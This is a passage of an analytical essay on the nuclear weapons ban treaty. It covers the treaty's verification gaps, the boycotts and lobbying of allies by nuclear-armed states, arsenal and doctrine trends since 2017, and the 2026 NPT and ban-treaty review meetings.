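Kmentt calls the criticism disingenuous. Members of the ban treaty must keep at least the safeguards obligations they had when they joined. Most states already have the protocol in place, so if they join they can no longer give it up, whereas the NPT would let them. For the others, the minimum is the same as in the NPT, and the text allows for stricter rules later. He adds that the ban requires a state giving up its nuclear weapons to accept inspections thorough enough to show that it has no undeclared material or activities, while the NPT requires no inspections of the five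 nuclear-weapon states.

Kmentt is right that the treaty does not lower the standard, but critics are also right that its drafters passed up a chance to raise it. Oddly, a former possessor must show that it is hiding nothing, while a state that never admitted to a weapons programme can join under the weaker agreement. The treaty also has no procedure of its own for checking a new member's declaration about its past. The UN Secretary-General only passes the declaration on to the other members.

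The more serious part of the criticism concerns disarmament itself. Article 4 depends on an international authority that the treaty does not name. If a possessor joined before the members had chosen one, the Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting. The treaty has no rules on how inspectors would count warheads, confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design, or look for hidden ones. The treaty also lets a state that joins before disarming wait until it has finished destroying its weapons to begin talks on its safeguards agreement. The state then has up to 18 months to bring the agreement into force.

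Supporters can reply that no single set of rules would fit both North Korea and the United States, and that it made sense to leave the details until a possessor was ready to negotiate them. Kmentt also argues that prohibition has to come first, because states are more likely to accept deep cuts and intrusive inspections for a weapon they have already declared unacceptable. That may be true, though the superpowers agreed on inspections during the Cold War without first declaring the weapons unacceptable. Leaving the verification details open has done no practical harm so far, because no possessor has applied to join. But a government thinking about joining could not find out who would inspect its arsenal, or how it could be sure that a rival was disarming at the same pace. In September 2026, nine years after the treaty's adoption, Kawasaki described the institutions and techniques for verifying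 disarmament as still under discussion.

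## How nuclear-armed states responded: boycotts, statements and pressure on allies

No nuclear-armed state helped to write the ban treaty, but several tried to stop it or to keep other countries out. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states jointly boycotted the first humanitarian conference. The United States later lobbied its allies against the treaty, warned Sweden not to sign and asked countries that had joined to withdraw. Campaigners take this as proof that the treaty matters, though it may show only that the United States wanted its allies to follow its policy.

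### The absence from Oslo

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declined Norway's invitation to the March 2013 meeting in Oslo. On its second day, their ambassadors explained why at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The American ambassador, Laura Kennedy, said the five had consulted one another before deciding, according to Schmitt, and all of them called the meeting a distraction.

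*The CD addresses Oslo* (Acheson and Dalbert, 2013) describes how the nuclear-armed states' arguments differed. Britain's Jo Adamson feared that the Oslo conference would distract from "a practical, step-by-step approach", and she rejected the view that nuclear weapons are illegitimate. Kennedy, speaking for the United States, said that her government fully understood what a detonation would do and was working to prevent one by securing fissile material and cutting arsenals. Russia's ambassador wanted to keep the subject in the Conference on Disarmament, with every nuclear-capable state present, and warned that moving it could cause all disarmament institutions to collapse. China's ambassador added that new forums would use up a limited budget.

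The complaint about distraction was weak. The Conference on Disarmament had not produced a treaty since the test-ban talks of 1996, so there was little progress to disrupt. Acheson and Dalbert also point out that the nuclear-weapon states willingly worked outside the UN when it suited them, for example at the Nuclear Security Summit. But Adamson also objected that some countries in Oslo wanted a ban, and she was right that the meetings were heading towards one. Eleven months later, the chair at Nayarit called for a legally binding instrument.

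The boycott didn't keep the subject off the agenda. Norway's foreign minister said the conference had "managed without them", because countries without nuclear weapons could discuss the matter too (Space Daily, *Norway Nuclear blast effects dire*). In April, *With or without them* (Fihn, 2013) reported that humanitarian effects had dominated a day of debate at an NPT meeting.

### Why the United States and Britain went to Vienna

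None of the five attended the Nayarit conference either. But on 7 November 2014, after reviewing the agenda and talking to Austria, the US State Department announced that it would attend the Vienna conference. It said Vienna was "not the appropriate venue for disarmament negotiations or pre-negotiation discussions" and that American delegates would not engage in any, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Attend Nuclear Meeting* (2014). Britain announced on 2 December, six days before the opening, that it would attend too.

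The Americans had several reasons to go. The Japan Times' *U.S. is first nuclear power to join conference* (2014) noted that attending would let Washington show its engagement in disarmament before the next NPT review conference, which was less than five months away. Allies such as Japan and South Korea were going anyway, and *Arms Control Association Welcomes U.S. Participation in Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Conference* (Kimball, 2014) suggested that an American presence would support them. Austria had also removed the main objection by promising not to launch negotiations. The British government faced pressure at home, where the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) cited repeated questions in Parliament and a motion that more than 60 MPs had signed.

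The United States and Britain seem to have gained something by attending the Vienna conference. At Nayarit, with none of the five nuclear-weapon states present, the chair declared a point of no return. At Vienna, the chair's summary included the step-by-step view, and Austria put its call to fill the legal gap in a separate national pledge. Allied complaints about Nayarit probably explain part of the difference.

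It also didn't stop the pledge, which soon had more than a hundred supporters. When the UN working group met in 2016, the United States stayed out. The trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor quoted a State Department spokesperson warning that a "polarizing and unverifiable ban treaty" could harm efforts that had already produced results.

### The 2016 paper to NATO

On 17 October 2016, ten days before the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on whether to start negotiations, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper on the military consequences of a ban. According to ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016), American officials wrote that efforts to negotiate a ban or to delegitimise deterrence were "fundamentally at odds with NATO's basic policies on deterrence". They asked allies to vote no rather than "merely abstain", and to stay out of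 any talks that followed.

The Americans also warned that a ban could affect countries that never joined it, even before it took effect, because states that had signed would already be trying not to defeat its purpose. But they were assessing a worst case. The lawyer Dan Joyner pointed out in Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) that the provisions they reviewed came from the UN working group's list of suggestions, and that he didn't know how much support each one had. The American paper is good evidence of what Washington feared from a strong treaty, but it was written before states adopted the actual text the following July.

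Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained after its parliament had supported a ban treaty. France's foreign ministry also wrote to French members of the European Parliament, asking them to oppose a resolution in favour of the talks.

How many votes the American paper changed is unclear, because Australia and 21 other states had already voted against the working group's report in August, and many allies had said in 2015 that there were no short cuts to disarmament. The paper's request that allies not abstain may have mattered more, since abstaining is the easiest way for an ally to show discomfort without voting against the United States.

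### The protest and the joint statements

When negotiations opened in New York on 27 March 2017, the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, held a news conference outside the hall with the ambassadors of Britain, France and about 20 other states. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. She said the United States had cut its nuclear weapons by 85 per cent under the NPT, according to Fox News' *US, Russia, China, others sit out nuclear ban talks at UN* (2017). The event lasted ten minutes, and Haley took no questions.

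The United States publicized its absence from the talks even though it was widely expected to stay away. Mizukawa (2017), in *First round of U.N. talks on nuclear ban treaty, Part 1*, reports an explanation from a Japanese diplomatic source. In 1996 the International Court of Justice had left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons to save itself from destruction, and according to the source, the Western powers feared that a ban treaty would lead the judges to rule such use illegal. North Korea could ignore that ruling, but governments that take international law seriously would find it harder to do so. This explanation is consistent with the three countries' careful denials that the treaty affects customary law, but it is one anonymous official's view of other governments' motives.

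If Haley wanted to discredit the talks, her protest partly failed. ICAN welcomed it because news organisations that usually ignore UN disarmament meetings covered this one. The New York Times gave the story about a quarter of a page and included ICAN's views, but interest faded quickly.

Within hours of the treaty's adoption on 7 July, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not "intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Their central argument, TASS reported, was that joining was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also complained that the treaty offered no solution to North Korea's weapons programme, according to the Jamaica Observer (2017). North Korea had tested its first intercontinental missile that week.

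The complaint about North Korea was true but proved little, because the step-by-step approach had not stopped North Korea either. "Ever" is also an odd word for governments that say they want a world without nuclear weapons, since such a world would presumably need a treaty to keep it that way.

### Sweden

Sweden, which worked closely with NATO but was not yet a member, voted for the treaty in July 2017, and its foreign minister, Margot Wallström, intended to sign it. At the end of August, Swedish newspapers reported that the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had written to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, to warn him of the consequences of signing. The Local's *US Defence Secretary Mattis warned Sweden not to sign anti-nuclear weapons treaty* (2017) cited one report that defence cooperation would suffer. Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over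 nuclear treaty* (2017) cited another that signing would rule out NATO membership later. Sweden's privileged partnership with NATO was up for renewal that October.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the letter, but its spokesman said that parts of the treaty "could potentially affect our ability to cooperate" with its members. Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for Europe, doubted that the threat was credible, because punishing a close friend in a dangerous region would damage American security too. He was less surprised by the lobbying itself, which his own office had done in the past.

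The American ambassador to NATO also warned Sweden, and Wallström replied in January 2018, "We do not care about threats," according to Daily Sabah's *Sweden defies US NATO threats over UN nuclear ban treaty* (2018). British and German officials gave similar warnings, ICAN says in *Swedish foreign minister wants to sign the ban*.

Wallström had meanwhile ordered an official inquiry into the consequences of joining, led by the diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin. In July 2019 she announced that Sweden would not sign for the time being. Space War's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* (2019) reported that she mentioned Sweden's concern that the text lacked clear definitions.

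The warnings may not have decided the matter, since Hultqvist reportedly opposed signing anyway. But Sweden already had concerns about the text when it voted for the treaty, so those concerns alone don't explain why a foreign minister who wanted to sign in 2017 gave up in 2019. American pressure probably helped the opponents of signing inside the government, though there's no way to tell how much.

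### The request to withdraw

By October 2020 the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect. The United States then wrote to governments that had ratified it. The Associated Press obtained the letter and reported on it in *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). American officials acknowledged the countries' sovereign right to join but told them, "you have made a strategic error and should withdraw". They wrote that the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament" and endangers the NPT, and that all five recognised nuclear powers and America's NATO allies were united against it.

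The letter failed. The treaty reached 50 ratifications within days of the report, and no member has withdrawn. Beatrice Fihn of ICAN saw "straightforward panic" in the request. She also accused the United States of insisting that states break their obligation to promote the treaty, but that obligation did not yet apply because the treaty was not in force.

### China, Russia, India and the others

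The United States, Britain and France were the most vocal, while the other six nuclear-armed states varied in their positions. The votes in the table are from December 2016, when the General Assembly authorised the negotiations, as listed by NTI.

| State | Humanitarian conferences attended, 2013–14 | Vote on starting negotiations | Joint statements against the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Vienna | No | 2017, 2018, 2025 |
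| Britain | Vienna | No | 2017, 2018, 2025 |
| France | None | No | 2017, 2018, 2025 |
| Russia | None | No | 2018 |
| China | None | Abstained | 2018 |
| India | All three | Abstained | None |
| Pakistan | All three | Abstained | None |
| Israel | None | No | None |
| North Korea | None | Absent, after voting yes in October | None |

Russia voted with the Western powers but did not join Haley's protest. China's votes were milder than its statements. It abstained in 2016 and later supported the UN study of the effects of nuclear war. But in October 2018 it signed the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* with the other four recognised nuclear powers, and the British government published the text. The five said that the ban "will not result in the elimination of a single weapon", that it contradicts the NPT, and that countries thinking of supporting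 it should "reflect seriously" on the implications for peace and security.

India and Pakistan could attend the humanitarian conferences more easily because they had no privileged position under the NPT to defend. India said it would rather negotiate a comprehensive convention in the Conference on Disarmament, where it would have a veto. North Korea's yes vote in October 2016 slightly undercuts Haley's rhetorical question, but the vote committed it to little, and it skipped the negotiations and went on testing.

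Alliances may explain the differences. The United States protects about thirty countries with its nuclear weapons, and Britain and France are members of NATO. China has no comparable group of allies to hold together, so it was freer to abstain.

### Umbrella states as observers

States that have not joined the treaty may attend its meetings as observers, and the stigma theory predicts that umbrella states will use this as a first step toward joining. That looked possible at the first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. Germany, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia attended, as did Finland and Sweden, which had applied to join NATO a month earlier. Germany's governing coalition had promised in 2021 to observe. The German delegate told the meeting that Germany wanted dialogue but could not join, because the treaty would conflict with its membership of a nuclear alliance.

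Germany, Norway, Belgium and Australia returned for the second meeting in 2023, but the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden did not. In 2025 Germany, Norway and Belgium stayed away too. The NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan were absent from the review conference that opened on 30 November 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

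Japan's government had not observed any of the earlier meetings either. Japanese media reported in 2017 that the United States opposed Japan's participation in the negotiations, and in 2021 that it had urged Japan not to attend the first meeting. *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi gave other reasons in November 2026: the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's deterrence policy, and attending "would send the wrong message" in a worsening security environment. He also said that disarmament needed the involvement of the nuclear-armed states, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*.

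Hiroshima's mayor said this went against the wishes of the bomb's survivors. Kawasaki argues that Japan could observe without joining, share its experience of caring for survivors, and take part in work on verifying disarmament, which might one day apply to its own neighbours. Germany's experience partly supports him, since Germany observed two meetings and continued to host American bombs. But Motegi worried about how others would interpret Japan's presence, and Japan has reason to be more cautious than Germany because it depends on a single ally and has China and North Korea nearby.

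The review conference still drew 75 members, 26 signatories and 46 observer states, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Its president, the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, took the turnout as a sign of growing interest in the nuclear threat. He may be right, but under the theory most pressure on possessors should come through their allies, and the allies had stopped attending. That is evidence against the theory, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did more to cause their absence than anything Washington wrote.

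### What a boycott gains and costs

A boycott mainly denies recognition to the forum. A government that negotiates a treaty accepts that the forum may deal with the question, even if it votes no at the end, and the nuclear-armed states did not accept this. Absence can also help a state in court. When the Marshall Islands brought a case against Britain, the International Court of Justice counted Britain's absence from the Nayarit conference in Britain's favour.

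The nuclear-armed states also applied the policy to the wording of UN resolutions. In 2017, the United States and other nuclear-armed states objected to every explicit or implicit reference to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals Shift at UN First Committee*. In October 2025, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers, still rejected such references.

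A joint boycott also makes allies easier to manage. If the United States had negotiated, each ally could have sought its own terms, but because it stayed out, any ally that attended had to justify doing so. The boycott also helped to make one of the opponents' arguments come true. In the debate before the mandate vote, one delegation complained that negotiations would engage only states that the NPT already bound (United Nations, 2016).

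A state that boycotts negotiations loses influence over the text, and how much it loses depends on the forum's rules. An absent state would give up a veto in the Conference on Disarmament, but only a voice and one vote in a forum that decides by voting. In October 2016, supporters of the mandate outnumbered opponents by more than three to one, enough to win even under a two-thirds rule, so the opponents could not have blocked the treaty by attending.

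If more umbrella states had joined the negotiations, they might have weakened the treaty. Supporters wanted them as members and would probably have conceded some wording to get them, perhaps on threats of use or on assistance to nuclear-armed allies. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons, tried to influence the negotiations alone, but the final text still banned hosting. Twenty or thirty delegations might have had more influence, or at least used up much of the 22 working days.

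The boycott was still probably the right choice for the United States. A softer treaty would have been easier for allies to join, and the 2016 paper suggests that Washington feared allies joining more than it feared harsh wording. By staying out of the negotiations, the opponents left the drafters free to write a treaty that few NATO governments could sign.

### Does the opposition show that the treaty matters?

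American officials said publicly that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would achieve nothing, while privately warning NATO that it could have serious military effects. ICAN sees a contradiction here, but both claims can be true, because a treaty could fail to remove a single Russian or Chinese warhead and still make it harder for the United States to base bombs in Belgium.

Washington acted mostly to keep its alliances together. The NATO paper, the protest and the warnings to Sweden and Japan all concerned allies or close partners. Chatham House (2021) describes NATO's opposition as strong and unified, but notes that several NATO partner countries have joined the treaty. The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, ratified it in 2021 and two years later gave American forces access to four more bases. This suggests that the threat to Sweden was a bluff, or at least a policy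 that applied only to countries close to NATO's nuclear planning.

The 2020 letter is harder to explain this way. It went to governments that had already ratified, few of which had any part in American nuclear plans, and it came as the treaty was about to become law. The United States seems to have worried about the norm itself. *How Great Powers Resist Emerging Norms* (Gibbons 2024) concludes that American resistance did not prevent the treaty, but that the United States seeks to keep the norm in "a state of limbo", so that it never becomes fully entrenched.

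These measures required little of the nuclear-armed states, however. A state that saw a serious threat to its arsenal would probably offer concessions or impose penalties, but these states mainly sent letters, cast votes and held a ten-minute news conference. Their opposition shows that American officials thought the treaty could spread to their allies. It is much weaker evidence that the treaty has changed what nuclear-armed states do with their weapons.

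The three Western powers have also become more careful about the humanitarian language they accept. In 2010 they accepted the NPT conference's statement of concern about the consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. In October 2025 they refused to support several resolutions, partly because the texts implied that any use would bring devastation on all mankind. They have a point, since one explosion could be a catastrophe without threatening everyone, and the climate studies support that distinction.

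## What nuclear-armed states have done since 2017: the observed effect of the treaty

American lobbying against the ban treaty showed that officials in Washington worried about it. Whether it has restrained anyone has to be judged from arsenals, budgets and war plans, and since 2017 most of these have moved in the opposite direction to what supporters hoped. The nine nuclear-armed states have more usable warheads than they had when 122 states adopted the treaty, and the last agreement limiting the two largest arsenals has expired. The ban has therefore not yet brought disarmament, but it may still have had some effect, because things could have been worse without it.

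### Arsenals, budgets and plans

The warhead figures below are estimates for January of each year, by Kristensen and Korda for 2026 and by their institute, SIPRI, for 2017.

| Indicator | 2017 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpiles | About 9,400 | 9,745 (2026) |
| All warheads, including retired ones | 14,935 | 12,187 (2026) |
| Warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 4,150 | 4,012 (2026) |
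| Projected ten-year cost of US nuclear forces | $400 billion (2017–26) | $946 billion (2025–34) |
| States modernising their arsenals | All nine | All nine, and most deployed new systems in 2025 |
| When Russia says it may answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons | If the state's existence is in danger | If there is a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territory (2024) |
| Countries hosting another state's nuclear weapons | Five | The same five, and Belarus by its own account |
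| Treaties limiting US and Russian nuclear forces | Two | None |

The total number of warheads has fallen by almost a fifth because the United States and Russia have been slowly dismantling old warheads they had already taken out of service. But the number available for use rose by about 300, with roughly 130 of those added in 2025.

The growth came from the seven states with smaller arsenals, which together went from about 1,135 warheads in 2017 to some 1,700. China accounts for most of the increase, having gone from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 by January 2025. The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of the usable stockpile, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise* (2026), but their combined total of around 8,100 warheads is some 200 lower than in 2017.

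Slightly fewer warheads are deployed now than in 2017, but the number has been rising again as states move weapons out of storage. India and China used to keep their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. SIPRI now thinks that both may occasionally deploy a few on missiles, and lists 12 such warheads for India, as The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026) reports. Keeping warheads on missiles affects the risk of accidents and hasty decisions, a main theme of the humanitarian conferences.

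Spending is harder to compare over time. The American figures in the table, from the Congressional Budget Office, include inflation, and the later period covers more of the expensive years of a programme, begun before the treaty, to replace American missiles, submarines and bombers. ICAN's first estimate for all nine states combined was $72.9 billion, for 2019. Its estimate for 2024 was more than $100 billion, an increase of roughly 12 per cent after adjusting for American inflation.

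Military doctrine has mostly become more permissive. Besides Russia's change in 2024, North Korea passed a law in 2022 that allows it to strike before an enemy does. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and it soon put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarines. China and India still officially promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026), SIPRI judges overall that growing reliance on nuclear weapons reverses decades of efforts to reduce their number and role.

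Nuclear sharing has also spread, although the ban treaty's clause on stationing was meant to end it. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey hosted American nuclear bombs in 2017, and all five still do. Belarus removed its commitment to be nuclear-free from its constitution in 2022, and Russia announced the following year that it would station nuclear weapons there. In 2025 Britain said it would buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026) describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its rule against allowing nuclear weapons into the country, as the United States develops a new nuclear cruise missile that it might deploy in East Asia.

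Arms control has nearly disappeared since 2017, when two treaties still limited American and Russian nuclear forces. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The other treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia stopped taking part in its inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told the ban treaty's members that the two countries had no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Moscow had proposed that both sides observe the old limits for another year, but Flatoff and Kimball report that in the spring Russia and China were still urging Washington to consider it.

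If stigma were already influencing nuclear-armed states, they would be cutting their arsenals or narrowing the circumstances in which they might use them. A few numbers are flat, and none of the large changes is toward cuts or restraint. The step-by-step theory, in which disarmament follows better relations, fits the record somewhat better, because arms control collapsed as relations between the great powers worsened. But the theory would have predicted the same outcome without the ban treaty, so its correct prediction is only weak evidence for it.

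### A treaty that has nearly stopped growing

On 30 November 2026 the ban treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed it without ratifying. Rahman pointed out that these two groups together make up a majority of the world's countries. Most of the parties joined early.

| Period | New parties | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2017 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018–2020 | 48 | 51 |
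| 2021–2022 | 17 | 68 |
| 2023–2024 | 5 | 73 |
| January 2025–November 2026 | 2 | 75 |

Some slowing was inevitable, because the most eager governments join first and the pool of likely members is limited. 122 states voted for the text, and 101 have now signed or joined. But at the pace of the past four years, it would take about fifteen years for just the states that have already signed to finish ratifying.

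The timing of the treaty's slowdown is a problem for the tipping-point model of how norms spread. The ban treaty passed the model's rough minimum, a third of all states, in 2022, but growth then fell from an average of 16 new parties a year in 2018–2020 to fewer than two. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made many European governments want nuclear protection more, which may explain part of the slowdown. Still, if the treaty has a tipping point, membership hasn't reached it.

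Counting members also leaves out how much they differ in size and influence. Indonesia, which ratified in 2024, has more people than dozens of the smaller members combined, and its ratification probably did more for the treaty's standing in Asia than those of several Pacific states. No NATO member or nuclear-armed state is among the 101.

### How the NPT conference treated the ban

Supporters of the ban also hoped to strengthen demands for disarmament within the older treaty, the NPT. Its members met in New York for four weeks, but on 22 May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft forward because he saw no consensus.

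The immediate obstacle was a dispute over Iran, and the ban treaty played no part in the collapse. The final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites.

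What happened to the disarmament section says more about the non-possessors' influence. The first draft was 13 pages long and the last was eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what delegates removed or weakened along the way:

- wording on the urgency of disarmament, and criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals;
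- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not give five states a right to keep their weapons indefinitely;
- references to no-first-use policies and to moratoriums on making fissile material;
- concern about nuclear sharing, including possible new arrangements.

Arab News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail* reported that a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START also disappeared. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. They left a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions.

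The non-possessors won one dispute, when a large majority stopped the United States from deleting support for the test-ban treaty. The final draft would also have given the non-possessors a structured, in-person discussion of the reports that the five nuclear-weapon states submit on their conduct. At the last session, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but China and Russia objected to picking out parts of the package, and nothing passed.

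A reference to the ban treaty survived every revision of the 2026 draft. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final version, although seven months earlier the three Western nuclear powers had rejected references to the treaty in UN resolutions. This is weak evidence of a softening, because the failed NPT draft of 2022 had also mentioned the treaty, and both drafts acknowledged that it exists without endorsing it. IPS (2026) reported that the 2026 draft made only a few references to the treaty and did not elaborate on the disarmament it requires. The draft also referred to the human and environmental harm from nuclear testing, which IPS described as a first. The ban's supporters have pushed hard on that subject and can reasonably claim some credit for its inclusion, although the draft was never adopted.

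Ireland, speaking for itself and five other countries that have long pressed for disarmament, complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility, while the states without nuclear weapons had shown a great deal. The ban treaty evidently hadn't given the latter enough leverage to win concessions under the consensus rule. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they ignored their promises on disarmament, they could not assume others would keep theirs on non-proliferation. The ban treaty's members have not abandoned those promises. None has left the NPT, so the fear that the ban would draw states out of it has not come true.

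### The first review of the ban treaty

The ban treaty's members met at UN headquarters from 30 November to 4 December 2026, without any of the nine nuclear-armed states. They met to review their progress on a plan of 50 actions, adopted in Vienna in 2022, on subjects such as recruiting members, helping victims and verifying disarmament.

From the third day they took these subjects one at a time, with a little over an hour for each. The government leading the work on a subject reported first, then other states spoke, then campaigners. Kawasaki's *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (2026) describes the session on victims, where speakers included an Indigenous Australian, survivors of tests in French Polynesia, a representative of Koreans who survived the atomic bombings, and a group that supports Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout from an American test at Bikini. People harmed by nuclear weapons rarely get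 that much time in disarmament talks, though here they were addressing governments that already agreed with them.

The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration rejects nuclear deterrence and calls on every other state to join as soon as possible. The members expressed alarm at rhetoric that could make the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal, military policies that rely more on them, and moves to deploy new types. They also asked nuclear-armed states to keep AI from deciding on nuclear use. *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), a report for the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, quotes a passage calling the treaty an indispensable part of the world's disarmament and non-proliferation system. The five recognised nuclear powers have instead said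 that the ban contradicts the NPT.

The most practical decision is that the United Nations will run a programme matching communities harmed by nuclear use or testing with governments, charities and others who offer help. An affected country can describe what it needs, such as cancer screening or the clean-up of a test site, and look for a donor through the UN, but nobody is obliged to offer anything.

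Members set up a special committee to work out how an international trust fund for victims and contaminated land would be run and financed. They had been discussing the fund but did not create it. The members next meet in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

The fund is difficult because of the scale of the damage and the treaty's membership. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. IPPNW told the conference that the fallout had caused around a million extra cancer deaths, an estimate that depends heavily on assumptions about very small doses but gives an idea of the scale. Unless non-members contributed, a fund would mostly move money among countries that had no part in causing the damage, and few of them are rich.

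Still, the matching programme is the clearest effect of the treaty so far. The treaty's members created it under Articles 6 and 7, and it is hard to imagine them doing so in another forum in 2026. It also doesn't require any nuclear-armed state to change its position. Whether it helps anyone will depend on offers that governments have yet to make.

### Banks and pension funds

Supporters usually count divestment among the treaty's main successes. In theory, investors leave first and production suffers as a result.

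The part about investors has some support. Campaigners who track the industry counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapons makers a year after the treaty took effect, and 260 by early 2025, a drop of 23 per cent. ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for civil servants, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies. It explained that changes in society, including at the international level, meant that nuclear weapons no longer fitted its policy. Governments had adopted the treaty six months earlier, and it is the most obvious international change ABP could have meant.

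ABP is therefore a plausible case of influence, but other cases are weaker. Norway's state oil fund, one of the world's largest investors, began excluding nuclear weapons makers more than a decade before the treaty. An investor can also drop off the campaigners' list for financial reasons, or because its holding falls below the minimum size they include.

The treaty probably caused some divestment, but there is almost no evidence that this has affected weapons programmes, and no sign that it has delayed or cancelled a weapon. Between the reports of early 2024 and early 2025, the number of investors fell, but the value of the shares and bonds they held rose from about $477 billion to $514 billion. When a pension fund sells a share, another investor buys it. The manufacturers' main customer is a government, which pays for development and can cover higher borrowing costs if it wants the weapon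 enough. Since the invasion of Ukraine, some European funds have also reversed their exclusions because they think Europe needs to rearm.

### Test victims in Britain and France

Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters on 4 December that the review conference had already affected nuclear powers. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and in the week of the conference France had widened its law on recognising and compensating test victims. She said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference, according to 95.5 WSB.

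The timing is suggestive, but it is poor evidence. Both measures have long domestic histories. British test veterans had campaigned for decades and won a medal from the government in 2022. France passed its compensation law in 2010, seven years before the ban treaty, and a French parliamentary inquiry called for changes to it in 2025. Laws and inquiries take months to prepare, so the conference can't have produced either measure by itself. At most it could have influenced when ministers acted, and even that claim would need support from a minister, a civil servant or a document.

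A more modest version of Parke's claim seems easier to accept, even for a sceptic. In this version, years of humanitarian diplomacy gave test victims a larger audience, which made them harder for governments to ignore, and the treaty was one influence among several. But neither measure involves giving up a weapon, and both governments are building new warheads while they compensate the victims of old tests.

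### Nuclear threats

In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use, the ban treaty's members held their first meeting and condemned all nuclear threats, "whether they be explicit or implicit". That November the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Six G20 members, including Russia, have nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters believe its members' statement influenced the G20's.

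Part of this is credible. Indonesia, which was hosting the G20, had signed the ban treaty, as had Brazil, and Mexico and South Africa were already members. They had recently helped to write, or at least endorsed, similar language. But Western governments had their own reasons to condemn Russian threats, and China's president had spoken against nuclear threats over Ukraine earlier that month. The treaty may have contributed wording and the support of a few committed governments, but the G20 was responding to the war and might well have written something like this without the treaty.

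The G20 sentence also left out what the ban's members had insisted on. The American, British and French leaders who signed the text did not think they were renouncing deterrence. Russia signed too, then lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use two years later. If the declaration discouraged nuclear threats, it did not do so enough to stop Russia from making them.

Non-possessors have also got two international studies they wanted, a gain that has drawn less notice. In the first, which IPPNW mentioned to the review conference, the World Health Organization will update its assessment of the health effects of nuclear war for the first time in more than thirty years, on the World Health Assembly's instructions. Ban treaty members led the push for the second, by a UN scientific panel due to report in 2027. The treaty's community of diplomats and doctors very likely helped bring about this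 research, which will inform governments but has not yet changed their behavior.

### "Not adequate pressure"

The Arms Control Association, though sympathetic to the treaty, gave the bluntest assessment at the review conference. Its representative, Libby Flatoff, credited the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing, but told delegates that it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". She listed developments over five years, including attacks on inspected nuclear facilities, threats to resume testing and steeply rising budgets, and said the treaty by itself was not an adequate response.

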